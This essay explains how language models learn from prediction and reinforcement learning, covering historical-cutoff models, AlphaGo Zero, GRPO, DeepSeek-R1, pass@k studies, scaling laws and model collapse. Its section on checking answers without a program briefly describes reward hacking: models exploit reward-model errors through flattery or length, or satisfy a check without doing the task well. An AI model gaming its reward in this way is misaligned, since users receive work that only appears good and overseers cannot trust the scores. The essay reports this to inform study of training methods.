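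Poor transcriptions make the shortage of text worse. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages performed only 30% as well as models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes, but it is built on modern models and sometimes inserts modern facts into the text.

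### How later knowledge gets in

Leakage has the opposite effect to small size, because later text in the training data can make a weak model look inspired. Talkie can produce details about the United Nations and the division of Germany, and an earlier version could describe Roosevelt's New Deal. Hla's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the model card for a stricter version of his system, says that the standard version was trained on "some post-1900 data".

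Luo, Shinnick and colleagues checked for leaks by asking each model about 1,744 historical events from a list covering 1700 to 2025. A modern model graded the answers. A strict pass required the right year and some correct detail that wasn't in the question, while a relaxed pass required only the detail. The chat version of TypewriterLM with the best strict score passed on 0.1% of events after 1913 under the strict rule and 0.6% under the relaxed rule. The chat version of talkie passed on 0.9% of events after 1930 under the relaxed rule.

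These low rates may understate how many later events leaked into the training text, because the models also fail to recall most of what they were supposed to learn. The same version of TypewriterLM passed the test on only 6.2% of events from before 1913, or 20.3% under the relaxed rule. If it recalled leaked events as readily as legitimate ones, about 3% of the later events would appear in its training text. The true share could be higher, since an event mentioned briefly in a footnote is harder to learn than one covered in many histories, or lower, since some relaxed passes may be lucky guesses.

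TypewriterLM gave 1918 as the year of Czechoslovakia's founding, and an earlier version described the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced these leaks to a series of reports on mineral resources that began in 1882 and to the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. The library catalogue dated every volume by the year its series started, so the filter let recent volumes through. Scientific journals are also long-running series, and a single misdated volume could contain the discovery being tested. Checking against a list of wars and treaties would not reveal it, so anyone testing whether a model can reach relativity would have to search the training text for relativity itself.

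Later training can also introduce modern influences. To turn talkie into a chatbot, Levine and colleagues first used etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other period sources, but then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its answers and trained it further on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this training, a smaller version wrote in the bulleted style of the modern web. GPT-1900's chat version was trained on answers written by modern models. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues were stricter and allowed only answers built from words in a pre-1913 source passage, though modern models still wrote some of the questions and screened the results.

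In a test of discovery, the judge matters more than the style. Hla's stricter version ends with reinforcement learning for discovery. If the judge in such a stage rewards answers that move towards modern physics, it can lead the model to the right theory even with no later text in the training data. Success would then not show what prediction can do.

### What would count as evidence?

A success would be informative for a model of any size. Suppose a model with a clean cutoff of 1900 read about the photoelectric effect, concluded that light carries energy in packets proportional to its frequency, and then worked out that the energy of the fastest electrons should rise linearly with frequency, as Robert Millikan confirmed by 1916. If it did this repeatedly, with no modern judge in its training, the claim that text prediction only passes on existing knowledge would be false.

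The model would also have to select this idea over the bad ones it produced. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why this is difficult. Discoveries and fabrications are both missing from the training text, and the paper proves that they can't be fully separated by how close they are to what the model has learned. If a model generates a thousand theories and a physicist from 2026 picks out the correct one, the physicist has contributed an important part of the discovery.

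If a historical model fails to reach relativity, it should be compared with a modern twin, a model of the same size that has read hundreds of accounts of the theory. If the twin can't solve new problems with relativity either, the historical model was too weak. The failure is evidence of a limit only if the twin uses the theory competently and the historical model never reaches it from the same observations. One such pair would be suggestive. The case would be much stronger if the pattern held over a hundredfold increase in training computation and the twin kept improving throughout.

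No published historical model is near that scale, and there may never be enough old text to reach it. Levine and colleagues estimated in April 2026 that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests using artificial worlds with hidden laws instead, since nobody could have written about those laws beforehand. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues tried something similar with simulated planets that obey Newton's law of gravity. According to 张, their model learned from the orbits but arrived at a different wrong law for each planetary system. Because the model was trained on orbits, this result is evidence about prediction in general more than about learning from human text.

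Easier targets would make better tests for existing models. Levine and colleagues list Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and the 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind photocopiers. Researchers could collect hundreds of such ideas, have each model propose solutions to the original problems, and plot the success rate against how many years after the cutoff each idea appeared. If larger models reached later ideas, that would count against the view that models can't go beyond the knowledge in their sources. If models of every size reached only ideas that were already half-formed by 1930, as the helicopter was, Gopnik's view would look much stronger.

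## What does reinforcement learning add to imitation?

The board game Go allows a clean comparison between copying people and learning from results, because it has fixed rules, a clear winner and a large archive of human games. A program can learn by imitating experts, by playing, or by imitating first and then playing. DeepMind built very strong Go programs both with and without human games.

### Go with and without human games

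The original AlphaGo first learned to imitate human players. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted the human's next move correctly 57% of the time. They then had a copy of the network play earlier versions of itself. The only reward came at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training made the copy's moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original network. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, without looking ahead. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% against Pachi.

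The finished program combined its networks with a search that tried out likely moves and replies before choosing a move. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started from a network with random weights and had it play itself. In each position the program ran 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, which took about 0.4 seconds. The network's guesses about which moves were promising and who was winning guided this search, and the search usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choice and the eventual winner, which made the next round of searching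 stronger. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the loss for each position was

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\ln p_a$$

where $z$ is the result of the game (+1 or −1), $v$ is the network's forecast of it, $\pi_a$ is the probability that the search gave to move $a$, and $p_a$ is the probability that the network gave to it. The second term is the same log loss that trains language models. AlphaGo Zero therefore learned by prediction too, but the player it learned to predict was a stronger version of itself.

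| Training | Games of self-play | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 4.9 million | AlphaGo Lee, which had beaten Lee Sedol | 100–0 |
| 40 days, larger network | 29 million | AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online | 89–11 |

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, although AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee exaggerates the value of training without human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When DeepMind tested network designs on identical data, two changes each added about 600 rating points, compared with a gap of about 1,450 between AlphaGo Lee and the final AlphaGo Zero.

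To isolate the effect of the human games, the team trained another network of AlphaGo Zero's design to predict the moves in them. This network played better at first, and it was better at predicting professionals' moves and who would win their games. Yet the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training. A player better than the professionals will sometimes choose different moves, so it will tend to predict theirs less well.

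AlphaGo Master used the same learning method and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and relied on some hand-designed inputs. Zero beat Master 89–11, which suggests that human data gives no lasting advantage in Go. The hand-designed inputs may have held Master back, so the result doesn't show that the human data did harm.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to play previously unknown variations more often. Silver and Hassabis's blog post *AlphaGo Zero* (2017) described the method as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quoted the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who concluded that reinforcement learning systems can do much better than those that rely on human expertise. Results like this are some of the best support for Sutton's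 case for learning from experience.

Go is unusually favourable to the method, though. A computer can simulate any position exactly and score any finished game. Every game also has a winner, so even two players making random moves produce a useful signal. The opponent improves at the same rate as the learner. A hard mathematics problem gives no signal until the learner solves it, so developers begin reinforcement learning for language with a model that already imitates people.

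### How a language model learns from checked answers

A language model trained by reinforcement learning needs a substitute for the win or loss that scores a game of Go. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several automatic checks that can provide one, including whether an answer is correct, what share of software tests pass, whether a proof is valid and what score a simulator gives. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a way of learning from such scores. GRPO had become the de facto standard by 2026, according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

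The model first writes several answers to the same question, and a program checks each one. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The training procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward $r_i$ and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

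Here $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The advantages in a group of 16 are as follows.

| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
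| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success on a hard question changes the model much more than another success on an easy one. If the model gets every answer right or every answer wrong, it learns nothing from the reward.

An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward the model should expect. GRPO uses the group average instead. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, GRPO needs less memory because it doesn't train a second network.

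The training procedure then adjusts the weights to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\Big]$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the adjusted weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. If the advantage is positive, raising $\rho_i$ raises the total. The clip removes any further benefit once $\rho_i$ has moved by more than $\epsilon$ in the favoured direction, so one lucky batch of answers can't change the model too much. The KL term penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

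*DeepSeekMath* also shows how close reinforcement learning is to imitation. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both change the weights to alter the probability of particular pieces of text. In fine-tuning, the text comes from a fixed set of examples that all count equally. In GRPO, the model writes the text itself, and the advantage determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, so the model can learn from its failures.

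DeepSeek tested how much it matters whether a model trains on its own latest answers. It fine-tuned two copies of a small model, one on correct answers written by the original model and the other on correct answers that it wrote itself as it improved. The two copies did about equally well early on, but the second was clearly better later.

This kind of training gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a correct solution contains a pointless detour or a harmless mistake, training reinforces that too. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) describes two ways to test the written reasoning. One cuts the reasoning short and measures how much the model's answer changes, and the other asks a second model to work out the answer from the reasoning. The paper concludes that rewarding only the final answer doesn't ensure that the reasoning passes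 either test, so a model's answers may improve without its explanations improving.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI's o1 had already used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. DeepSeek gave the first open demonstration by releasing its models and describing their training in the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and later in *Nature*. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started from a base model and skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. They rewarded the model for correct answers and for using a simple format that separated its reasoning from its answer.

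Each training step used 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 answers to each. Over 10,400 steps, it wrote about 5.3 million answers, and each question came up once or twice. The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7%. Both figures are far above the average human competitor's score. Some early accounts, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give 71.0% instead of 77.9%.

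The model's answers grew longer during training, although it was not rewarded for length. It began to check its work and try alternative approaches, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step. The penalty for drifting from the reference copy was small ($\beta = 0.001$), and the researchers replaced that copy with the current model every 400 steps, so nothing kept the model close to its pretrained state for long.

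The output of the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To build a more usable successor, DeepSeek-R1, the team began with supervised fine-tuning on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. After this stage, the model scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, and reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%. A few thousand examples can't teach a model much new mathematics, so pretraining had probably supplied most of the knowledge, and the examples helped the model use it. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models have substantial potential for reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation can unlock it.

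### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

To study whether reinforcement learning can give a model an ability that pretraining didn't supply, researchers often use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts is $1-0.95^{64}$, or about 96%. A model that usually fails on a single attempt may therefore still be able to solve the problem.

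Suppose a base model has this 5% chance of solving each problem in a test, and after training it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the others. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 60% and the base model 5%. With 64 attempts per problem, the trained model still scores 60%, but the base model scores 96%. Training has made the model far more useful but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

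Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They tested open models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion weights, on mathematics, programming and problems with images, before and after training with verifiable rewards. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts.

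In one experiment, researchers tracked a model with 7 billion weights through 450 steps of GRPO and tested it on competition problems it had not trained on.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues also looked at which problems each model could solve. On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems when it had many attempts. The trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved all but one of those. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model quicker to find solutions that it could already reach.

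The first AlphaGo had shown a similar trade-off. The network trained by self-play was stronger when it played on its own, but the network trained to imitate human moves worked better inside the search. Silver and colleagues thought this was probably because people consider a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

Lucky guesses inflate some of the scores at large $k$. The answer to an AIME problem is always a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to some of the hardest problems it had solved, and judged that most of the problems had at least one valid solution.

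Even a solution printed as a correct example contains two arithmetic errors. The model has to find how many residents of a town own all four of certain items, and it uses the right formula and gets the right answer, 73. But it adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905, so the mistakes cancel. Guessing can't explain the whole pattern, though, because the pattern also appears in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

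In a separate comparison in the same paper, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts the two were allowed. Imitation expanded what the model could do in this case, while reinforcement learning did not. But the teacher was a much larger model that had itself been through reinforcement learning, and distillation can only pass on an ability that another system already has.

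### Can reinforcement learning reach harder problems?

GRPO is weak on the problems that would teach a model most. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem. On DeepSeek-R1-Zero's schedule, it would get about 26 attempts at that problem over all of training, and the chance that at least one would succeed is about 2.5%. If they all fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from them. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* adds that rewards are especially sparse when a model has never met the subject or style of reasoning before.

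Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this with a small amount of teaching. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those just within or just beyond its reach. They picked 20 of these problems, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions, and went back to ordinary GRPO. They did this three times with each of five models of 7 to 8 billion weights. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while their method raised it by 9.8 points.

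Across all five models, there were 538 cases in which a starting model failed a test problem in all 256 attempts. After the extra teaching, the models solved 226 of these, but they could no longer solve 38 problems that they could solve before. Combining reinforcement learning with imitation of the teacher's solutions clearly extended what the models could do, but these results don't show what reinforcement learning could do alone.

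The average for ordinary reinforcement learning combines very different results. The table gives the change in pass@256, in percentage points, calculated from Cai and colleagues' scores.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.4 | +24.5 | +4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +3.3 | 0 | +0.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | −3.4 | +3.3 | +6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −13.3 | 0 | −1.7 |
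| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −16.6 | −10.0 | −18.2 |

Without a teacher, Qwen3-8B became able to solve many more problems, while Llama became able to solve many fewer. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a change of ten percentage points is just three problems, but the gains for Qwen3-8B and the losses for Llama appear on all three tests. These figures don't fit a general rule that reinforcement learning never extends the range of problems a model can solve, or a rule that it always does.

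Some of the starting scores in this study are suspiciously low. Qwen2.5-7B solved 17.7% of the MATH500 problems in one attempt, whereas Yue and colleagues measured 34.5% for the same model. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved only 15.2%, although its developers had already trained it to reason. A tight limit on answer length or strict formatting rules could explain these scores. If so, part of the improvement may have come from models learning to finish within the limit or format their answers correctly, rather than getting better at mathematics.

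The amount of training also matters. Yue and colleagues tracked their model over 450 training steps, less than a twentieth of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run, and left open whether much more training would change the result. Cai and colleagues cite *ProRL* (2025), a study of prolonged reinforcement learning, as evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can extend a model's abilities. This control matters because pass@256 fell further as training went on in Yue and colleagues' experiment.

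Studies that control what a model learns before reinforcement learning could separate the contributions of the two stages more cleanly. Cai and colleagues report that one such study, *Echo Chamber* (2025), suggests that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviour from pretraining. They also cite controlled work that supports practising on problems at the edge of a model's competence, which are hard enough to teach it something but easy enough for it to solve occasionally. The two results are compatible, because a model must have learned enough in pretraining for some problems to be at that edge.

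Results from a variant of GRPO fit the view that reliability accounts for much of the gain. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (October 2026) reports that a model with 1.5 billion weights scored 6.0 points higher with the variant than with ordinary GRPO when given one attempt, but only 2.1 points higher when given four. The lead would shrink in this way if the variant mainly helped the model find familiar solutions sooner. Four attempts are too few to show whether it also helped the model find new ones.

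Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a problem requires 20 correct steps in a row, and the base model gets each step right half the time. It has about a one in a million chance of solving the problem, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. Now suppose practice on two- and three-step problems, which the model sometimes solves, raises its reliability to 90% per step. It will then solve the 20-step problem on about 12% of attempts. The model has gained an ability by the pass@256 measure, even though it could already perform every step and has only learned to combine them reliably.

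In the extreme case of AlphaGo Zero, the untrained network gave some probability to every legal move, so in principle it could have played a perfect game by accident, but nobody would say that it already knew how to play Go. Yue and colleagues accept that success within an impossibly large number of attempts doesn't show ability, but argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts is a realistic number. That is a reasonable standard, but it makes the distinction between finding an existing ability and creating a new one depend on how many attempts a researcher can run.

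The findings therefore conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Short, ordinary training runs on small models mostly improve reliability and can reduce the variety of solutions. Longer runs, suitable problems or a little teaching can extend a model's abilities, at least on some mathematics. None of these comparisons covers the largest commercial models, whose developers seldom release the base versions needed for such a test.

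Even if Yue and colleagues are right about current methods, the limit they describe is well above what the trained models achieved. On the problems used for training, reinforcement learning raised the share their model solved in one attempt from 9.9% to 42.5%, while the base model could solve 67.2% within 256 attempts. Better pretraining would also raise the limit. A solution that appears once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is correct, so making it appear on the first attempt can in practice be a new ability.

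### What if no program can check the answer?

No program can decide whether an essay is good or whether advice to a grieving friend is kind. People disagree about such things, and the quality of work may depend on who it is for. *SARL* (2026) calls reinforcement learning's dependence on checkable answers a "bottleneck of verifiability".

The usual substitute is a reward model, a network trained to score answers using the preferences of people or another model. DeepSeek used one to turn its reasoning system into a general assistant. Guo and colleagues had an earlier DeepSeek model compare each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled, and kept 66,000 pairs where it clearly preferred one answer. They also balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers so that the reward model wouldn't score answers higher just for being long. They trained a second network on 106,000 labelled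 examples to detect unsafe answers.

The last stage of training, which included these rewards, raised DeepSeek-R1's score on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness, from 75.6 to 92.3. Its score on AIME 2024 rose by less than two points. Arena-Hard is graded by another language model, and DeepSeek had collected its 66,000 preferences with that test's prompt format, so some of the Arena-Hard gain may come from learning to produce answers that this kind of grader scores highly.

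A model under training will also find ways to get high scores without doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons, explains that a reward model, which learns to score answers, only approximates what people want, so the model being trained can exploit its errors. Flattery might raise a reward model's score, but it can't raise a score that depends on whether a program passes its tests.

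GRPO can magnify a very small flaw in the reward model. Suppose 16 answers are equally good, but the reward model gives 0.71 to the eight longer ones and 0.70 to the eight shorter ones. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this 0.01 difference into advantages of +1 and −1. This pushes the model towards longer answers as strongly as it would be pushed towards correct ones if half of its solutions to a mathematics problem were right.

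Guo and colleagues used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because more training with them could lead to reward hacking. They used no learned rewards for mathematics and programming. For tasks without a reliable reward signal, they had people write or label examples and used reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps, so imitation kept a large role in those tasks.

*What Broke & Why*, from November 2026, still advises developers to make a task checkable if they can. For instance, a program can check whether a summary contains particular facts, even though it can't judge the summary as a whole. But the model may learn to satisfy only the check, and write a summary that contains every required fact but is hard to read. *SARL* proposes rewarding the structure of a model's reasoning, without using correct answers at all. This applies to more kinds of work, but a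 well-structured argument can still reach a false conclusion.

Guo and colleagues expect machines trained this way to surpass people at any task that a checker can evaluate effectively. On other tasks, progress still depends on what the judge can recognise. This limit is looser than that of imitation, because people can often recognise work that is better than anything they could produce. Developers could sometimes train on real outcomes instead, as researchers did when they trained GPT-4.1 on the results of past AI experiments. For a business strategy, waiting for the outcome could take years.

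## Has training by prediction stopped improving models?

Yue and colleagues' results suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes a base model's existing abilities more reliable. If so, further progress depends partly on better base models. By late 2024, many people in the field expected base models to stop improving, because each gain from pretraining cost more than the last and the supply of human text was finite.

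### Why each gain costs more than the last

Loss falls smoothly as developers scale up pretraining. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that it follows a power law in computation, text and number of weights. The podcast CoRecursive uses their charts to explain why adding more hardware worked so well. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

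$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, and it corresponds to the entropy of the writing. The second term is the added loss from a limited network, and the third is the added loss from limited text.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated $E$ at 1.69, $A$ at 406.4, $B$ at 410.7, $a$ at 0.34 and $b$ at 0.28. The table applies these values to Chinchilla, the model they built, and to two imaginary models, each with ten times the weights and ten times the text of the one before. Because computation grows with the product of weights and text, each imaginary model takes a hundred times as much computation to train as the one before.

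| Weights | Training tokens | Relative computation | Network penalty | Text penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by about 0.12 and the second by about 0.06. Returns diminish because the exponents are small. Halving the text penalty takes about twelve times as much text.

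The formula's curve approaches $E$ more and more slowly, with no sudden stop. It describes one training recipe, so a better network design, cleaner text or a better training procedure changes the constants and shifts the whole curve. The constants are also uncertain. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, reanalysed the data in 2024 and found that the published values fitted it poorly. They estimated $E$ at about 1.82.

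### One internet

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos and colleagues, 2024), also from Epoch AI, estimates the usable stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure leaves out text too poor to be useful and allows for training on the rest several times. If datasets kept growing at the same rate, developers would be using all of it between 2026 and 2032. An earlier version, from 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026.

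Hoffmann and colleagues' constants imply that a network of unlimited size trained on 300 trillion tokens would still have a text penalty of about 0.036. That is roughly 15% of the gap between Chinchilla and perfect prediction, so most of the possible improvement would be available before the text ran out. This estimate applies the formula far beyond the models it was fitted to, and nobody knows which abilities depend on the last few hundredths of improvement.

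Sutskever made the shortage famous in a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. Pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end", he said, because computing power keeps growing while "we have but one internet". He compared data to fossil fuel, and suggested that agents, synthetic data (text written by models) and more computation at the time of answering might succeed pretraining. His argument was about the supply of text, and did not imply that a model trained on all available text would have reached the limit of what prediction can teach.

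Two months later OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it called its largest model yet, and many users were disappointed. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% on the 2024 AIME, the mathematics competition that DeepSeek also used, while OpenAI's much cheaper reasoning model o3-mini scored 87.3%. OpenAI charged thirty times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API within five months.

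But o3-mini had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. GPT-4o, which like GPT-4.5 answered without long reasoning, had scored 9.3%. GPT-4.5 clearly improved on that, though some of the gain may have come from changes OpenAI made to the later stages of training rather than from pretraining. The gain took a lot of compute, as the scaling law predicts, and people were disappointed because reinforcement learning was then producing larger gains with less.

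### Can models supply the missing text?

Synthetic data is the obvious way round a shortage of human writing, since a model can produce as much of it as a developer can pay for. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) is a well-known warning about this approach. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, fine-tuned the next model on that text, and repeated the cycle. The ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

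When each model is trained on text written by the one before it, the models can get worse, which is called model collapse. Rare facts are lost first. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions some unusual fact, and a model writes a thousand sentences for its successor. There is about a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. If so, no later generation can recover it. Each generation also adds its own errors to the ones it inherits.

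The experiment is harsher than what developers do, because each generation threw away the real text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, the models got only slightly worse. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, then compared replacing old data with adding to it. For a simple statistical model that fits a line to noisy data, they could calculate the result exactly. Let $c$ be the error after training on real data alone. After $n$ generations the errors are

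$$\text{replacing: } cn \qquad\qquad \text{adding: at most } c\left(1+\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{9}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{n^2}\right)$$

The first grows without limit, while the second never exceeds about $1.64c$, because by the tenth generation the new text is only a tenth of the total and its mistakes add little error. In small language models trained on children's stories, loss likewise rose when synthetic stories replaced the earlier ones, but not when the researchers kept them all.

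So synthetic data need not ruin a model as long as human text stays in the mixture, but that doesn't mean it will make the model better. A model that trains on its own unselected output mostly gets back what it has already learned. It can learn more if something outside the model sorts the output, such as a test that a program has to pass, or if a stronger model writes the text, because the test or the stronger model adds new information. Developers evidently find synthetic data worthwhile. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, lists synthetic data, experiments and reinforcement learning as the things Anthropic needs large amounts of computing power for.

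### OpenAI's flat years

Developers long treated pretraining loss as a trade secret, so outsiders could only guess how it was changing. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes most AI techniques as ways of using the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. He wants developers to track loss together, partly to agree on limits to it, and acknowledges that the figures help OpenAI's competitors.

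OpenAI measured every base model on the same set of internal code, which it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The first model to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. These losses can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.94, because code is more predictable than prose.

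A model with a loss of 0.91 gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 40%, and a model with a loss of 0.76 gives it about 47%. These probabilities multiply across tokens, so the second model would give a typical stretch of 100 tokens a probability about three million times higher.

Nearly all of that improvement came late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the move to reasoning models. The one exception he names is GPT-4.5, which predicted text clearly better than its predecessors even though people took it as evidence that pretraining was finished.

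Anthropic's scientists have compared some of these losses with a measure of ability. The losses are OpenAI's, and the scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
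| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are close to a controlled comparison because their base models predicted code about equally well. Yet o3 scored 22 points higher, which is about sixteen months of progress at the usual rate for the best models, measured by Epoch AI at 16.6 points a year. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a better base model than o3 but scored 12 points lower. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

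Anthropic's models went through a similar period. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's test text, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

o3 differs from GPT-4o both in its reinforcement learning and in writing a long chain of thought before it answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more computation at the time of answering and reasoning tokens all arrived within the same few months, when progress sped up on three of the report's four measures of ability. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, which is based on a test called WeirdML V2. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on. This exception suggests that the speed-up was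 strongest on the kind of work developers were training for.

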